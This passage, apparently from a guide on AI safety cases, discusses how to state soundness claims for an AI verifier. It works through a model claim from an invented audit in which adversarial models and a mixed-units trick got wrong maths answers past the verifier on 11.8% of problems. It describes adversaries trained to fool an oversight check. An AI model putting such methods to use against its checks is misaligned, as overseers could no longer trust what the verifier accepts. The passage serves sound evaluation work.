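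Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and five failed training runs, with their 45% bound, would do little to strengthen it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more generally because they mostly try to justify a system once it is built, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For a verifier, that practice means planning the attacks before training starts and repeating them whenever the prover or the questions change.

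### A model claim

A claim of soundness should name the attackers, their budget, the inputs and the statistical confidence. The repaired verifier from the invented audit can serve as an example. Suppose that the attacks in the retest together broke 118 of the 1,000 problems. The auditors could then write:

> We tested version 2 of the verifier on 1,000 school mathematics problems that no attacker had practised on. At the threshold we used, it accepts 92% of correct solutions. At least one attack got a wrong final answer accepted on 118 problems (11.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.9% to 13.9%). We checked all 118 by hand. We used a new adversary from a third model family, old solutions from an earlier adversary, and a trick with mixed units that four teachers found in 80 hours of work on version 1. The new adversary trained for 1,000 steps against version 2 and got wrong final answers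 accepted on 73 problems. A similar adversary took 700 steps to find a flaw we had planted in a copy of version 1. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from our choice of problems. We trained one new adversary once, so we cannot say how often another run would do better. We did not test other subjects or attackers with larger budgets.

This claim shows the tutoring service that outsiders can fool the verifier much more often than the co-trained prover can, and that the verifier fails to meet the service's 5% limit. It also shows that the evidence comes from more than one model family, which Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness does not require. If someone later finds a new exploit, the claim remains an accurate record of the test, but the service should stop relying on the 11.8% figure until the auditors have measured how many problems the exploit works on.
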